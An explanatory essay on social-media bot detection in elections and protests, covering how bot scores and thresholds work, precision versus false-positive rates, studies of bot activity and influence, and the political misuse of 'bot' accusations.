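# Bot detection during elections and protests: why it matters and how its accuracy is judged

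## What a bot detector does

A bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Many bots are harmless, such as those that post earthquake warnings or news headlines. Malicious social bots pose as people to manipulate opinion, for example by making a candidate look more popular than he is. Bot detection is the attempt to tell automated accounts from human ones. It matters most during elections and protests, when a reporter or politician may take a few thousand posts as a sign of what the public thinks, and an accusation of fakery can discredit sincere posters.

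A bot detector is a program that classifies accounts as human-operated or automated. People outside the platform can't see who or what is typing, so the detector works from an account's public information: its profile, its posts and their timing, and the accounts it follows. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this choice between two classes as the usual task. It is a simplification, because on some accounts a person writes some of the posts and software produces the rest. Researchers call these accounts cyborgs and disagree about whether they count as bots.

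### From an account to a percentage

In most studies, the detector turns an account's profile and recent behaviour into numbers and uses them to compute a bot score, usually between 0 and 1. The more the account resembles the bots in the detector's training data, the higher the score. The researcher then picks a threshold, flags accounts that score above it as bots, and treats the rest as human. Finally, the researcher reports the share of accounts that were flagged.

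In one of the best-known estimates of bot activity, Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, attributed about a fifth of the Twitter conversation about the election to bots. They collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts. Twitter's limits on data requests prevented them from scoring every account, so they scored the 50,000 most active. Using a threshold of 0.5, they classified 7,183 accounts as bots and 40,163 as human, and left 2,654 undecided. They extended these proportions to the remaining accounts and estimated that there were at least 400,000 bots (about 15% of the accounts) and 3.8 million bot tweets (nearly 19% of the total).

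The detector never examined 98% of the accounts behind the estimate. The 50,000 accounts it did examine had posted about 60% of the tweets, so the 19% figure is better supported than the 400,000. But these were the most active 2% of accounts, not a random sample, and the estimate of 400,000 bots holds only if quiet accounts are bots as often as active ones.

Researchers also choose the threshold above which an account counts as a bot, since there is no official cutoff. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide to the research tool Botometer, reports that 0.5 is the most common threshold in the literature, though some studies use 0.7 or 0.8. It also warns against reading a raw score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the account is a bot. The score means only that the account is more bot-like than one with a lower score, such as 0.3.

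The choice of threshold can reverse a finding. To demonstrate this, Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares, and compared their bot activity. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a threshold of 0.7, Apple had the larger share. Many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, between the two thresholds, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1. The samples were small, and the researchers draw no general conclusion about either market. They recommend labeling some accounts by hand and choosing the threshold that performs best on them, or repeating the analysis at several thresholds to see whether the result holds.

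Cresci and colleagues prefer continuous scores to yes-or-no labels because a scale can express partial automation. Such scores suit a researcher comparing two groups of accounts, but they are less useful to a platform that has to decide whether to suspend an account.

Even the last step, counting, can produce very different numbers. Bots' share of accounts can differ from their share of posts, since one account may post hundreds of times. A large network may also have little to do with the topic being studied, so a headline could correctly give either the size of the whole network or the number of accounts posting about the topic. According to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X (formerly Twitter) uncovered a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 were posting in a way that could distort the American debate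 on AI and energy policy.

### Who uses the verdicts

Platforms use bot detectors to remove accounts. In July 2026 X took down 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). In October, three weeks before the US midterm elections, it announced that it had suspended another 13,000 accounts, which it linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia. X described these as fake accounts that took part in "coordinated inauthentic behavior", according to Sunil's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026). An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it. A paid employee can run one by hand, using a false name and a stolen photograph, so the 13,000 accounts were not necessarily bots.

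Researchers use a detector's results in two ways. Some study whom the bots support, whom they reply to, and how far their posts travel. Others study public opinion and first use a detector to remove bots from their data, which also removes the opinions of any people it wrongly flags. Academic findings also reach the platforms, and Cresci and colleagues cite cases in which a platform removed malicious bots after a study had identified them.

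Monitoring companies examine online conversations for signs of manipulation, and journalists report their results. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, an Atlanta television station covered the Georgia governor's race using an analysis by one such company, Cyabra. As many as 1 in 4 replies on X came from accounts that Cyabra classified as inauthentic during periods that included debate week. That figure is a peak, not an average. The headline of the story, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), also included a question about how often "a bot" was writing the comments. But Cyabra had not determined who operated the accounts, and an account can fall into its inauthentic category without being automated.

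The same week, Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, identified particular accounts instead of publishing a percentage. It tied them to Spamouflage, a long-running influence campaign that analysts link to China. One had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a Philippine culture blog. Tang (2026) reports in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that Graphika could not determine whether someone had hijacked the account or its original owner had sold it. A claim like this covers far fewer accounts than "1 in 4", but outsiders can examine the account and dispute the claim.

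Ordinary users check accounts as well. Botometer, the most widely used detection service, let anyone enter a Twitter name on its public website and get a score. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, examined its logs from September 2020 to June 2023. Excluding bulk queries by researchers and programmers, individuals made about 1.18 million checks, covering some 835,000 accounts. The logs do not show why people ran these checks. Yang and colleagues noticed that some people used a high score to justify calling their opponents bots. They consider this a misuse of the tool because it can be wrong about any single account, and an automated account need not be deceptive.

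### Right and wrong verdicts

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on who acts on it, but the kinds of error are the same for everyone. Suppose 1,000 accounts have posted about an election and 50 of them are bots. A detector flags 80 of the 1,000 accounts. These accounts are invented, so the table can show whether each one is a bot.

| | Really a bot | Really a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as a bot** | 40 (bots found) | 40 (false positives) | 80 |
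| **Not flagged** | 10 (bots missed) | 910 (humans left alone) | 920 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In an example with 1,000 accounts, 50 are bots, and the detector flags 40 of the bots and 40 of the humans. The base rate, the true share of bots among the accounts examined, is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Recall, the share of bots that the detector flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of humans that the detector flags, is 40 out of 950, or about 4.2%. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

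A false-positive rate of 4.2% and a precision of 50% describe the same 40 people wrongly flagged as bots, although the first figure sounds more reassuring. The false-positive rate divides those 40 by all the humans in the sample, most of whom nobody suspected. Precision divides the number of bots found by the number of accounts flagged, so it falls as bots become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Someone who has just read that a certain account "is a bot" needs the precision to judge that claim. If a platform suspended all 80 flagged accounts, it would silence 40 real people and remove 40 bots.

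Even specialists sometimes confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues describe a threshold at which 10% of the flagged accounts are human, and call this "a false positive rate of 10%". The standard term for this is 90% precision. The false-positive rate at that threshold could be far lower than 10%, but calculating it requires knowing how many humans the detector did not flag.

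In the table's example, a researcher who counts flagged accounts would report that 8% of the accounts are bots, when the true figure is 5%. The estimate is too high because false positives outnumber missed bots, and it would be correct only if the two numbers happened to be equal.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The detector in the table is right about 40 bots and 910 humans, so it is 95% accurate. A program that calls every account human is also 95% accurate, because it is right about all 950 humans and wrong about only the 50 bots, yet its recall is zero. When 5% of accounts are bots, a detector can therefore be 95% accurate whether or not it is useful, and readers need its recall and precision to tell.

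Outside an invented example, nobody knows the true status of every account, so researchers train and test detectors on labels that they treat as correct, called ground truth. Some labels come from people who review accounts one by one. Others come from accounts whose nature seems plain, such as bots that declare themselves, fake followers bought from a vendor, or celebrities. Yang and colleagues, who maintain Botometer, acknowledge that these labels are a substitute for the truth. Researchers have no agreed working definition of a social bot, and even experienced ones cannot easily classify accounts in the grey area between human and automated behaviour. Yang and colleagues argue that the labelled collections still contain enough typical bots to build a practical tool. That seems fair, but every published recall or precision figure measures agreement with the labels, so it is only as reliable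 as they are.

Researchers usually test a detector by training it on some of the labelled accounts and running it on the rest. Cresci and colleagues consider the result only a proxy for performance on unknown accounts, and they recommend that anyone who uses a detector, even a well-established one, check some of its classifications by hand.

### Why elections and protests are hard cases

Posting a lot, repeating the same words, using a brand-new account and acting together with others can all be signs of automation, but ordinary people also do all of these things in a political crisis. When Evo Morales resigned as president of Bolivia in November 2019, amid protests over a disputed election, 17,427 accounts posted a hashtag denying that there had been a coup. Nearly 30% of them had been created that month, and almost 5,000 on the day after the resignation, according to First Draft's *The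 not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*. They may have been a bot operation, or Bolivians who joined Twitter because their government had just fallen, and the creation dates alone don't show which. In a study of Britain's EU referendum, some of the bot-like accounts belonged to real campaigners acting together. Before the British election of 2019, hundreds of commenters repeated "brilliant" and "fantastic" under posts on Boris Johnson's Facebook page, some adding what looked like broken computer code. A sociologist told First Draft that they were most likely bots, but the BBC found real people behind them, a few of whom had pasted in the code as a joke. People also tend to suspect an account when it is busier than usual. Elmas found that accounts posted at twice their normal rate or more on 16.2% of the days when someone first checked them, against 10.9% of comparison days. The public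 also wants an answer before it votes. WSB-TV published Cyabra's figure at eleven o'clock on the night before the election, too late for anyone to check the accounts by hand before the polls opened.

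## What automated accounts have done in elections and protests

Claims about bots in politics fall into three kinds, each stronger than the last. The first is that bots were present, meaning that software wrote some of the posts. The second is that people saw or shared those posts, which researchers call exposure. The third is influence, meaning that bots changed what people believed or how they voted. Proving one claim does not prove the next, because a bot's followers may all be bots, and a voter can see its posts without changing her mind. Most published figures concern presence.

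### Counting bots and their posts

Bessi and Ferrara estimated that bots wrote nearly 19% of tweets about the 2016 US election. They used BotOrNot, an early version of Botometer that drew on more than a thousand features of each account. In a quiet week, accounts classified as human posted 5,000 to 10,000 tweets an hour, and accounts classified as bots posted 1,000 to 2,000. After the first debates, the first group reached 60,000 to 80,000 an hour, while the second peaked at about 10,000. Bessi and Ferrara suggest that bots promote an agenda at a steady rate whatever happens, while people post in response to the news. They warned that bots could alter public opinion, but they had no data on opinions and used the bots' position in the network of accounts as a stand-in for influence.

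*Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) analysed more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics, from August 2018, shortly before Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency, to June 2022. It focused more on what bots did than on how many there were. Accounts were flagged using scores from BotometerLite, a slimmer version of Botometer for large collections, at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At the two lower thresholds, original tweets made up only 5–10% of the flagged accounts' output, and most of the rest was retweets and replies. At the 0.9 threshold, replies rose from about a quarter of the flagged accounts' tweets to nearly 80% after the election, while replies stayed between 20% and 40% of human accounts' tweets.

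Bal and Pacheco also compared what bots and humans tweeted about in October 2018. They used a program that groups words that tend to occur together, and ran it separately on the bot and human tweets. Bolsonaro's name recurred in the bot topics, alongside words such as "president" and "campaign". The human topics covered more candidates, the mechanics of voting, the economy and personal reflections on democracy. Bal and Pacheco conclude that bots amplified a narrow agenda.

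Some of Bal and Pacheco's other results depend on the threshold. Accounts flagged at 0.5 and 0.7 were emotionally flatter than the humans, which would suit scripted posting, but those flagged at 0.9 had sharper emotional spikes than the humans. The surge in replies is also clearest at 0.9, where the fewest accounts qualify, so a small group of very busy accounts could have produced it. Bal and Pacheco interpret the surge as an attempt to infiltrate conversations, but they had no record of who read the replies.

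Suspicious activity appeared in live comments on TikTok broadcasts by Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, shortly before the 2026 parliamentary election. In *CIB Analysis*, Biro, Timofte and colleagues (2026) collected 257,667 comments by 12,558 users from 19 broadcasts between 18 and 29 March. They used a tool made by Qriton Technologies, where two of them work, to look for coordinated behaviour, and found identical text repeated hundreds or thousands of times within a single broadcast.

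The 257,667 comments that Biro and colleagues captured include genuine ones. They consider the repetition indicative of automation, but also describe strings copied and pasted on instruction, which people can do by hand. They argue that the flood was meant to crowd out real discussion and did not need to persuade anyone. If so, it could have done harm without changing a single opinion. To test that, researchers would need to find out how many genuine comments viewers missed, or how many people gave up commenting.

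Governments also use bots against their domestic opponents. Stukal and colleagues (2022) studied pro-government bots on Russian Twitter and found that they reacted more strongly to opposition activity online than to street protests. In September 2026, days before Russia's parliamentary election, the Telegram channels of several independent Russian news outlets gained thousands of suspicious subscribers. Meduza, one of the affected outlets, described this as an apparent bot attack by unknown perpetrators in *Russian Telegram channels are suddenly gaining thousands of suspicious new followers* (2026). In such an attack, assuming that a channel's owner bought its fake followers would mean blaming the target.

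### What fake accounts cost before an election

All of these findings rest on somebody's judgement that certain accounts are not ordinary people. The price of verifying new accounts is a separate kind of evidence. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone to confirm that a person is opening the account, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

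The price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before national elections, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The study covered eight large platforms and 61 elections held between the summers of 2024 and 2025, and it found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. The researchers attribute the difference to the visible phone numbers on Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, which reveal the country of registration. Anyone posing as a local needs a local number, so demand for accounts registered in that country rises. By contrast, a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing.

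The explanation fits the pattern, but prices don't show who was buying. Scammers and marketers use the same vendors, and a shortage of SIM cards would also push prices up. Some of the most important operators may never appear in the index because state actors often use their own infrastructure, as the University of Cambridge team acknowledges. The increases were also unlikely to deter buyers. WhatsApp verifications averaged $1.02 worldwide, so a 15% increase adds about 15 cents. Across all platforms, the average was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, compared with $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification.

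Researchers can also buy fake engagement themselves, so they know which accounts are fake without using a detector. *Social Media Manipulation*, a report from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, describes an experiment in which more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 units of paid engagement across seven platforms. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate in the series so far. The experiment shows that manipulation is easy to buy, but not how much of it political campaigns buy.

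### Whether anyone saw the posts

One of the best-known studies of how bots reach people covers the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence, which Spain's government opposed and which ended in clashes with police. For *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) collected about 3.6 million tweets from 523,000 users between 22 September and 3 October. They built a statistical model that classified each account from ten items of profile data. It labelled nearly a third of the users as bots and attributed 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies to them. In tests on labelled accounts, the model caught 99% of the bots but also flagged 12% of the humans, so if it was equally accurate on the Catalan data, nearly a third is an overestimate.

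The researchers then mapped interactions between accounts and found that about 19% went from bots to humans. About three-quarters of these were retweets, in which a bot shares a person's post with its own followers. The researchers also had people code 2,413 tweets by hand, and found that the bots mainly promoted news headlines from prominent accounts. Much of what the bots spread was therefore written by people and news organisations.

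To see which accounts mattered most, Stella and colleagues kept only pairs of users with repeated kinds of contact, which left about 12,000 users. They ranked these users with PageRank, a measure first used for web pages, which scores each account by how often someone following links at random would end up there. The average human's score was 1.8 times the average bot's. The bots were at the edge of the network but directed most of their activity at the best-connected people.

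Other results were more worrying. Human supporters of independence directed almost 100 times as many interactions at bots as their human opponents did. Only bots linked the hashtag "sonunesbesties" ("they are beasts") to other hashtags in the pro-independence group. Stella and colleagues conclude that bots exposed people to more inflammatory content and could have worsened the conflict. Their data show that bots posted such material and targeted popular accounts, but not how many people read it. Tweets by people turned sharply negative on referendum day, as did the bots' retweets and mentions of people, but the violence that day would explain this even if the bots had no influence.

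De Domenico returned to the question with Sandra González-Bailón in 2021. Their conclusion is the title of their paper: *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*. At the time, Twitter gave its verified badge mainly to public figures and organisations. The comparison matters because a bot may draw more attention than an average user but much less than a newspaper or a party leader.

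A few exceptional posts may matter more than the average post. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021), a survey of earlier research, describes an analysis of 14 million Twitter messages from 2016 and 2017 in which bots played a disproportionate role in spreading articles from unreliable sources. In an Italian debate on immigration, however, the unreliable material that bots shared often stayed within a few clusters of users. According to the survey, a false story generally needs real users to spread it, however often bots repeat it.

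The Russian operation Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, makes fake news videos, often with the logos of real news organisations, and spreads them through bots, trolls and anonymous outlets. On the day of the 2024 US election, none of a set of its election-fraud videos had passed 7,000 views, according to *Investigation* (2024) by DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council. One post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. Others had more than 100 reposts and likes, nearly all of which seemed to come from a single bot network that also promoted cryptocurrency.

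Oremus and Jiménez (2025), in *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*, report on a later analysis of 135 of the operation's posts. Social media users largely ignored 134 of them, and most of the likes and shares came from bots. The remaining post, a video making false claims about the US foreign aid agency, spread widely after Elon Musk reposted it. Experts told Oremus and Jiménez that this one success probably made the whole campaign worthwhile for its backers, because artificial intelligence had made the videos so cheap to produce. The average reach of the 135 posts would therefore be a very poor measure of the campaign.

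The same operation targeted the November 2026 US midterms. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos in which well-known actors, under a CNN logo, appeared to call Democrats criminals and urge people not to vote for them. The videos appeared in at least eight posts on X on 11 and 12 September. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots and gave Matryoshka its name, attributed the posts to the network. A month later, Bloomberg reported that the operators were also using bots to inflate the view counts of such fakes, as quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

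Outsiders most often judge a post's exposure by its view count, which the operators had falsified here, and the gap between that count and the real audience may have been very large. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written digest of the press coverage, cites Antibot4Navalny's observation that posts jumped to 200,000 views in the first hour and then stopped growing. It also cites an estimate in Mother Jones that one such post had probably reached only a few thousand X users. These figures are tentative because the digest is second-hand, but fake views are certainly cheap. A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that about ten euros buys some 90,000 of them, so 200,000 would cost a little over twenty euros.

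Platforms have better records, and a study that used them found that 49 deceptive networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users during the 2020 US elections, about 15% of the platform's active American adults. Three of the networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, according to Stanford University's *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?*. One of the successful networks operated from Kosovo and copied material from Fox News to make money. Another was run by Rally Forge, an Arizona marketing firm that posted through fake profiles. The study shows that some deceptive accounts reach a very large audience but most don't, though the accounts it covered were not necessarily automated.

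### Whether bots change minds or votes

*Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) comes closer to measuring an effect. Li and colleagues tested whether activists who had more bots around them at the height of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests later lost more of their ties to one another. They collected about 2.5 million tweets from 7 and 8 June 2020, just after the largest day of demonstrations, and focused on a core of 92,078 users linked by retweets. They counted an account as a bot if Botometer scored it above 0.65 and at least one of their own classifiers also labelled it a bot. By that test, 55% of the core were bots, though the share fell to as low as 42% with stricter thresholds.

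Li and colleagues measured cohesion with the clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible pairs among a person's human contacts that are connected. Someone with four human contacts has six possible pairs, so three connected pairs give a coefficient of 0.5. The researchers calculated this for 3,291 people in June and again for 1–2 September, and counted the ties between each person's contacts and bots in June. They left out the person's own ties to bots because people choose those themselves. They also made a similar comparison for several hundred tightly knit groups.

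People whose contacts had more ties to bots in June saw a larger fall in clustering by September, and the groups showed the same pattern. After correcting for the overlap between people's networks, Li and colleagues estimate an overall coefficient of −0.040 with a standard error of 0.019, which is just statistically significant by the usual test. The loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement, whose coefficient is −0.065 (the +0.125 for everyone else plus a difference of −0.190). Among people who were neutral or opposed, having contacts with more ties to bots went with slightly more cohesion later.

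Li and colleagues suggest that bots add noise, which makes talking to other people less rewarding. Their design can't rule out simpler explanations. Bots may be drawn to the most heated conversations, which may lose the most ties once they cool, with or without bots. The researchers accounted for each person's connections in early May, before the protests, but not for everything that distinguishes a heated conversation from a quiet one. The detector may also have mistaken some tireless activists for bots, in which case part of the "bot exposure" was contact with other activists. A lost tie means only that two people stopped retweeting each other, and both may still have been active in the movement. An earlier paper by the same team, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), reported a change in activists' mood but no loss of engagement.

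None of these studies measured votes, and only a few tried to measure any change in people. Such changes are hard to measure partly because outside researchers can usually see who posted or reposted, but not who only read a post. The Twitter programme that gave Li and colleagues a full archive of tweets has since closed. A harder problem is that bot operators choose their targets. If bots target voters who are already angry, those voters will be angrier than others afterwards, even if they ignored every bot.

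A platform could test whether bots change people's opinions or votes by hiding posts by known bots from a random half of its users and leaving the other half's feeds alone. Deceiving a random selection of voters instead would be unethical. The platform would need to be confident about which accounts were bots, log what each person saw, and compare the two halves' opinions or votes through surveys or turnout records. It would be better to assign whole clusters of connected users to one half or the other, because a story hidden from one person could otherwise reach them through a friend's repost.

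Such an experiment would also have to be very large. Suppose bots shift support for a candidate by half a percentage point in a close two-way race. An 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual level of significance requires about 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each half, or about 157,000 when *d* = 0.005. This assumes that everyone in the unfiltered half sees the bots' posts. If only one person in ten sees them, the average difference shrinks to a twentieth of a percentage point, and each half needs nearly 16 million people. Assigning people in clusters raises the number further. A survey of a few thousand voters that finds no effect therefore doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election.

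Researchers can run very large experiments with a platform's help, as Bond and colleagues did in a study of political mobilisation with 61 million participants, published in 2012. It would be easier to study the platforms' own mass suspensions. When X suspends thousands of accounts on a single day, researchers could compare people who had been seeing those accounts' posts with similar people who had not, before and after the suspension. They would still need X to tell them who had seen the posts.

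## How suspicion of bots affects political argument

Undetected bots can mislead the public, but so can wrongly believing that political opponents are bots. Someone who mistakes a real person for a bot has no reason to answer their argument, and a politician who mistakes a protest for a bot campaign has no reason to consider its demands. This error is hard to study because people usually leave no record of their suspicions.

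### Which accounts people check

Elmas treats each query in Botometer's logs as a sign of suspicion. To isolate checks by individuals from some 250 million queries, Elmas removed every requester who had ever sent more than 500 queries in a day, as well as those who sent more than ten with a typical gap of under ten seconds. This left 1.18 million checks by about 139,000 requesters, who rarely checked the same accounts. Of the accounts they checked, 85.3% were checked only once, and the 100 most-checked accounts received only 2.8% of all checks.

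Elmas compared the checked accounts with a background sample of Twitter accounts, drawn from a 1% stream of public tweets.

| | Checked accounts | Background sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Median age** | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| **30 days old or younger** | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| **Median followers** | 591 | 154 |
| **Median tweets ever posted** | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| **Tweeting mainly in English** | 61.8% | 33.7% |
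| **Automatic name ending in digits** | 9.6% | 8.8% |

The checked accounts were mostly old and hardly more likely than others to have a string of digits in their names, although people often picture bots as new accounts with such names. Twitter advised users not to assume that an account with a peculiar name is a bot. The checked accounts were more distinctive in their subject matter. Political, cryptocurrency and promotional terms were more common in their profiles and tweets than in the background sample, as were the hashtags #resist and #maga, which come from opposite sides of American politics. Fans of Korean pop groups, who post heavily and repetitively under pseudonyms, were among the least likely to be checked.

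This suggests that people suspect accounts more for what they advocate than for how mechanically they post. But Elmas allows for another explanation, that people who use an English-language tool may come across more American politics than Korean pop.

Botometer's scores gave little support to most of the suspicion. The median checked account scored 0.35, and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less. Suspicion was more reliable when several people shared it. Among accounts that at least five requesters had checked on a single day, the median was 0.63, and Twitter later suspended these accounts more often than other checked accounts. But crowds could still be wrong. Among these heavily checked accounts, those that were mostly replying to others that day had the lowest median of any group, 0.48, and Elmas suggests that when a crowd checks a combative arguer, the account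 is usually human.

### Elon Musk and the "bot attack"

Elmas defines a spike as five or more requesters checking the same account on one day, and counts 1,859 spikes. The largest involved Elon Musk's account, which 217 requesters checked on 5 August 2022 and 161 checked the next day. His legal dispute with Twitter over the number of bots dominated the news that week. A surge of similar size had followed his claim in May that 20% of accounts were bots.

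On 3 October 2022, Musk asked his followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine and Russia. When the vote turned against the plan, he blamed a "bot attack". On 22 and 23 October, checks concentrated on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, a Ukrainian presidential adviser who had publicly opposed the plan. Elmas links these checks to Musk's accusation and to a renewed quarrel between Musk and Ukrainian officials. The link is plausible, but the checks came nearly three weeks after the poll, and the logs do not show what prompted them. Checking in general did not follow the news closely either. Monthly checks were higher in periods when more people searched Google for "twitter bots" (correlation 0.41), but month-to-month changes in the two had almost no correlation (−0.04).

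A query can't show whether the person behind it sincerely suspected the account, wanted ammunition for an argument, or was trying out the tool. Some people were probably checking themselves. Botometer let users say what they thought an account was, and 3,528 of the 5,710 responses were "human". Of the explanations given with those responses, 87.8% appealed to identity or personal knowledge, such as saying that the account was the user's own or belonged to a friend. Some people therefore used the tool to insist that they were real, though those who leave feedback are not typical users.

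### "Bot" as an insult

Public accusations reveal more about motive. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) examined every available English reply on Twitter between 2007 and 2022 that contained the word "bot" (about 22 million). Two annotators labelled 2,000 of these replies, which the researchers used to train a language model to recognise accusations. The model classified more than 9 million replies as accusations. When tested on replies it had not seen, it found 92% of the accusations, and 94% of the replies it flagged were accusations.

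The word "bot" changed meaning around 2017, after Donald Trump's election made bots a news story. Before 2017, an average of 17.4% of the replies containing "bot" each year were accusations. From 2017, the average was 46.3%. Assenmacher and colleagues also found that people first used "bot" in similar contexts to words like "software", "script" and "machine", and later to words like "troll", "idiot" and "moron". The accusations also became more abusive, while a comparison set of ordinary replies did not.

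Early bot accusations often targeted accounts that kept posting the same greeting, or companies that answered every complaint with the same sentence. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations were about politics, including Trump and Biden, vaccines and masks.

To check whether the accused accounts looked automated, the researchers obtained Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. More of them scored low than high, and accounts accused before 2017 scored much higher than those accused later. Scores were only weakly related to how many people had accused an account, with a rank correlation of 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards. The comparison over time is imperfect, because Botometer scored the accounts as they were when the researchers ran the study, sometimes years after the accusation, and newer bots may be harder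 for it to detect. Still, the researchers' advice not to train or test detectors on accusations as though they were ground truth seems sound.

Across all checked accounts, Elmas found a correlation of only 0.05 between an account's score and the number of times it was checked. Repeatedly checked accounts did have higher scores, but they were a small group, and the typical account was checked just once.

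Assenmacher and colleagues also estimated the politics of the accuser and the accused in 2,670 exchanges between American users, based on the political accounts each followed. Most often, a left-leaning user accused a right-leaning one of being a bot. Users on the left accused each other more often than users on the right, who seldom did. It is unclear from the study whether the right had more bots or the left was quicker to suspect them.

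### Judging opponents and overestimating bots

Experiments can test for partisan bias more directly, because everyone judges the same accounts. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people whether each of 24 Twitter accounts was a human or a bot. They expected participants to judge ambiguous accounts to be bots more often when the accounts' politics differed from their own. The sample as a whole did not do so, but more experienced Twitter users did. Wischnewski and colleagues think these users may call an account a bot to express disagreement, without necessarily believing that software runs it. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), participants mostly used detection software to confirm an opinion they already had.

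An effect in one subgroup of 151 people is weak evidence on its own. In *Not our kind of crowd!*, Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025) add support from two more datasets, the first of which is a survey of 452 Twitter users. They conclude that partisanship distorts how people picture bots, how well they identify them and how willing they are to interact with them.

People also seem to think that bots are more common than they are. For *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), Yan, Yang and colleagues at Indiana University recruited 964 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant viewed 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, and tried to tell which were bots, without learning the answers. The average participant guessed that 31.9% of social media accounts were bots before the task and 37.8% afterwards, an increase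 of about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers cite an academic estimate of 9–15% for Twitter, and Musk's higher figure was 20%. Those estimates cover only Twitter, though, while the participants were guessing about social media in general.

Participants also thought that other people were easier to influence than they were. On a five-point scale, they rated bots' influence on the average user at 3.1 and on themselves at 2.0. This 1.1-point gap is larger than the standard deviation of answers to either question (0.9). Participants' confidence in spotting bots barely predicted their accuracy, explaining less than 1% of the variation. In the second of the two experiments, the share who wanted the strictest regulation rose from 27.1% before the task to 38.6% after it. Yan and colleagues had no control group that answered the questions twice without doing the task, so being asked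 again may account for part of these changes. The lack of a control group doesn't affect the high first guess or the gap between self and others, because both appeared before the task began.

The Indiana study was back in the news in October 2026. Ukrainian drones had hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex within four days, and a story spread that the strikes had silenced Russia's bots. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, repeated it. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers*, reports that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections. Researchers replied that the chart behind the story showed Yandex's web crawlers, which collect web pages for a search engine, not trolls. Some users also shared graphs of a drop in X posts containing "Free Palestine" as a sign that bots had been writing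 them. Some of the graphs included an unfinished day, according to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026).

Others claimed that pro-Trump accounts and supporters of Germany's far-right AfD had suddenly gone quiet. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, points out that much of the apparent confirmation came from anecdotes about how social media felt. In Texty.org.ua's Ukrainian article on the Indiana study, *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* (2026), she attributes part of the story's appeal to the comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real. The strikes may have had a small effect. Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, reports a later Ukrainian study in which pro-Kremlin messaging on three of five topics fell on the days when strikes halted two of the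 data centres. But the study found only indirect signs of a partial dip, which give no reason to think that ordinary Trump or AfD supporters were Russian bots.

### Protesters dismissed as bots

In early 2019, as the European Parliament prepared to vote on a copyright directive, many opponents wrote to their representatives. They feared that its Article 13 would force websites to install filters that also blocked lawful uploads. Sven Schulze, a German member of the Parliament, complained on Twitter that the messages all came from Gmail addresses and asked Google whether this fake campaign was really necessary. Techdirt's *German Politician Thinks Gmail Constituent Messages Are All Faked By Google* (2019) pointed out that Gmail had 1.5 billion users, so the addresses were no proof that the messages were fake.

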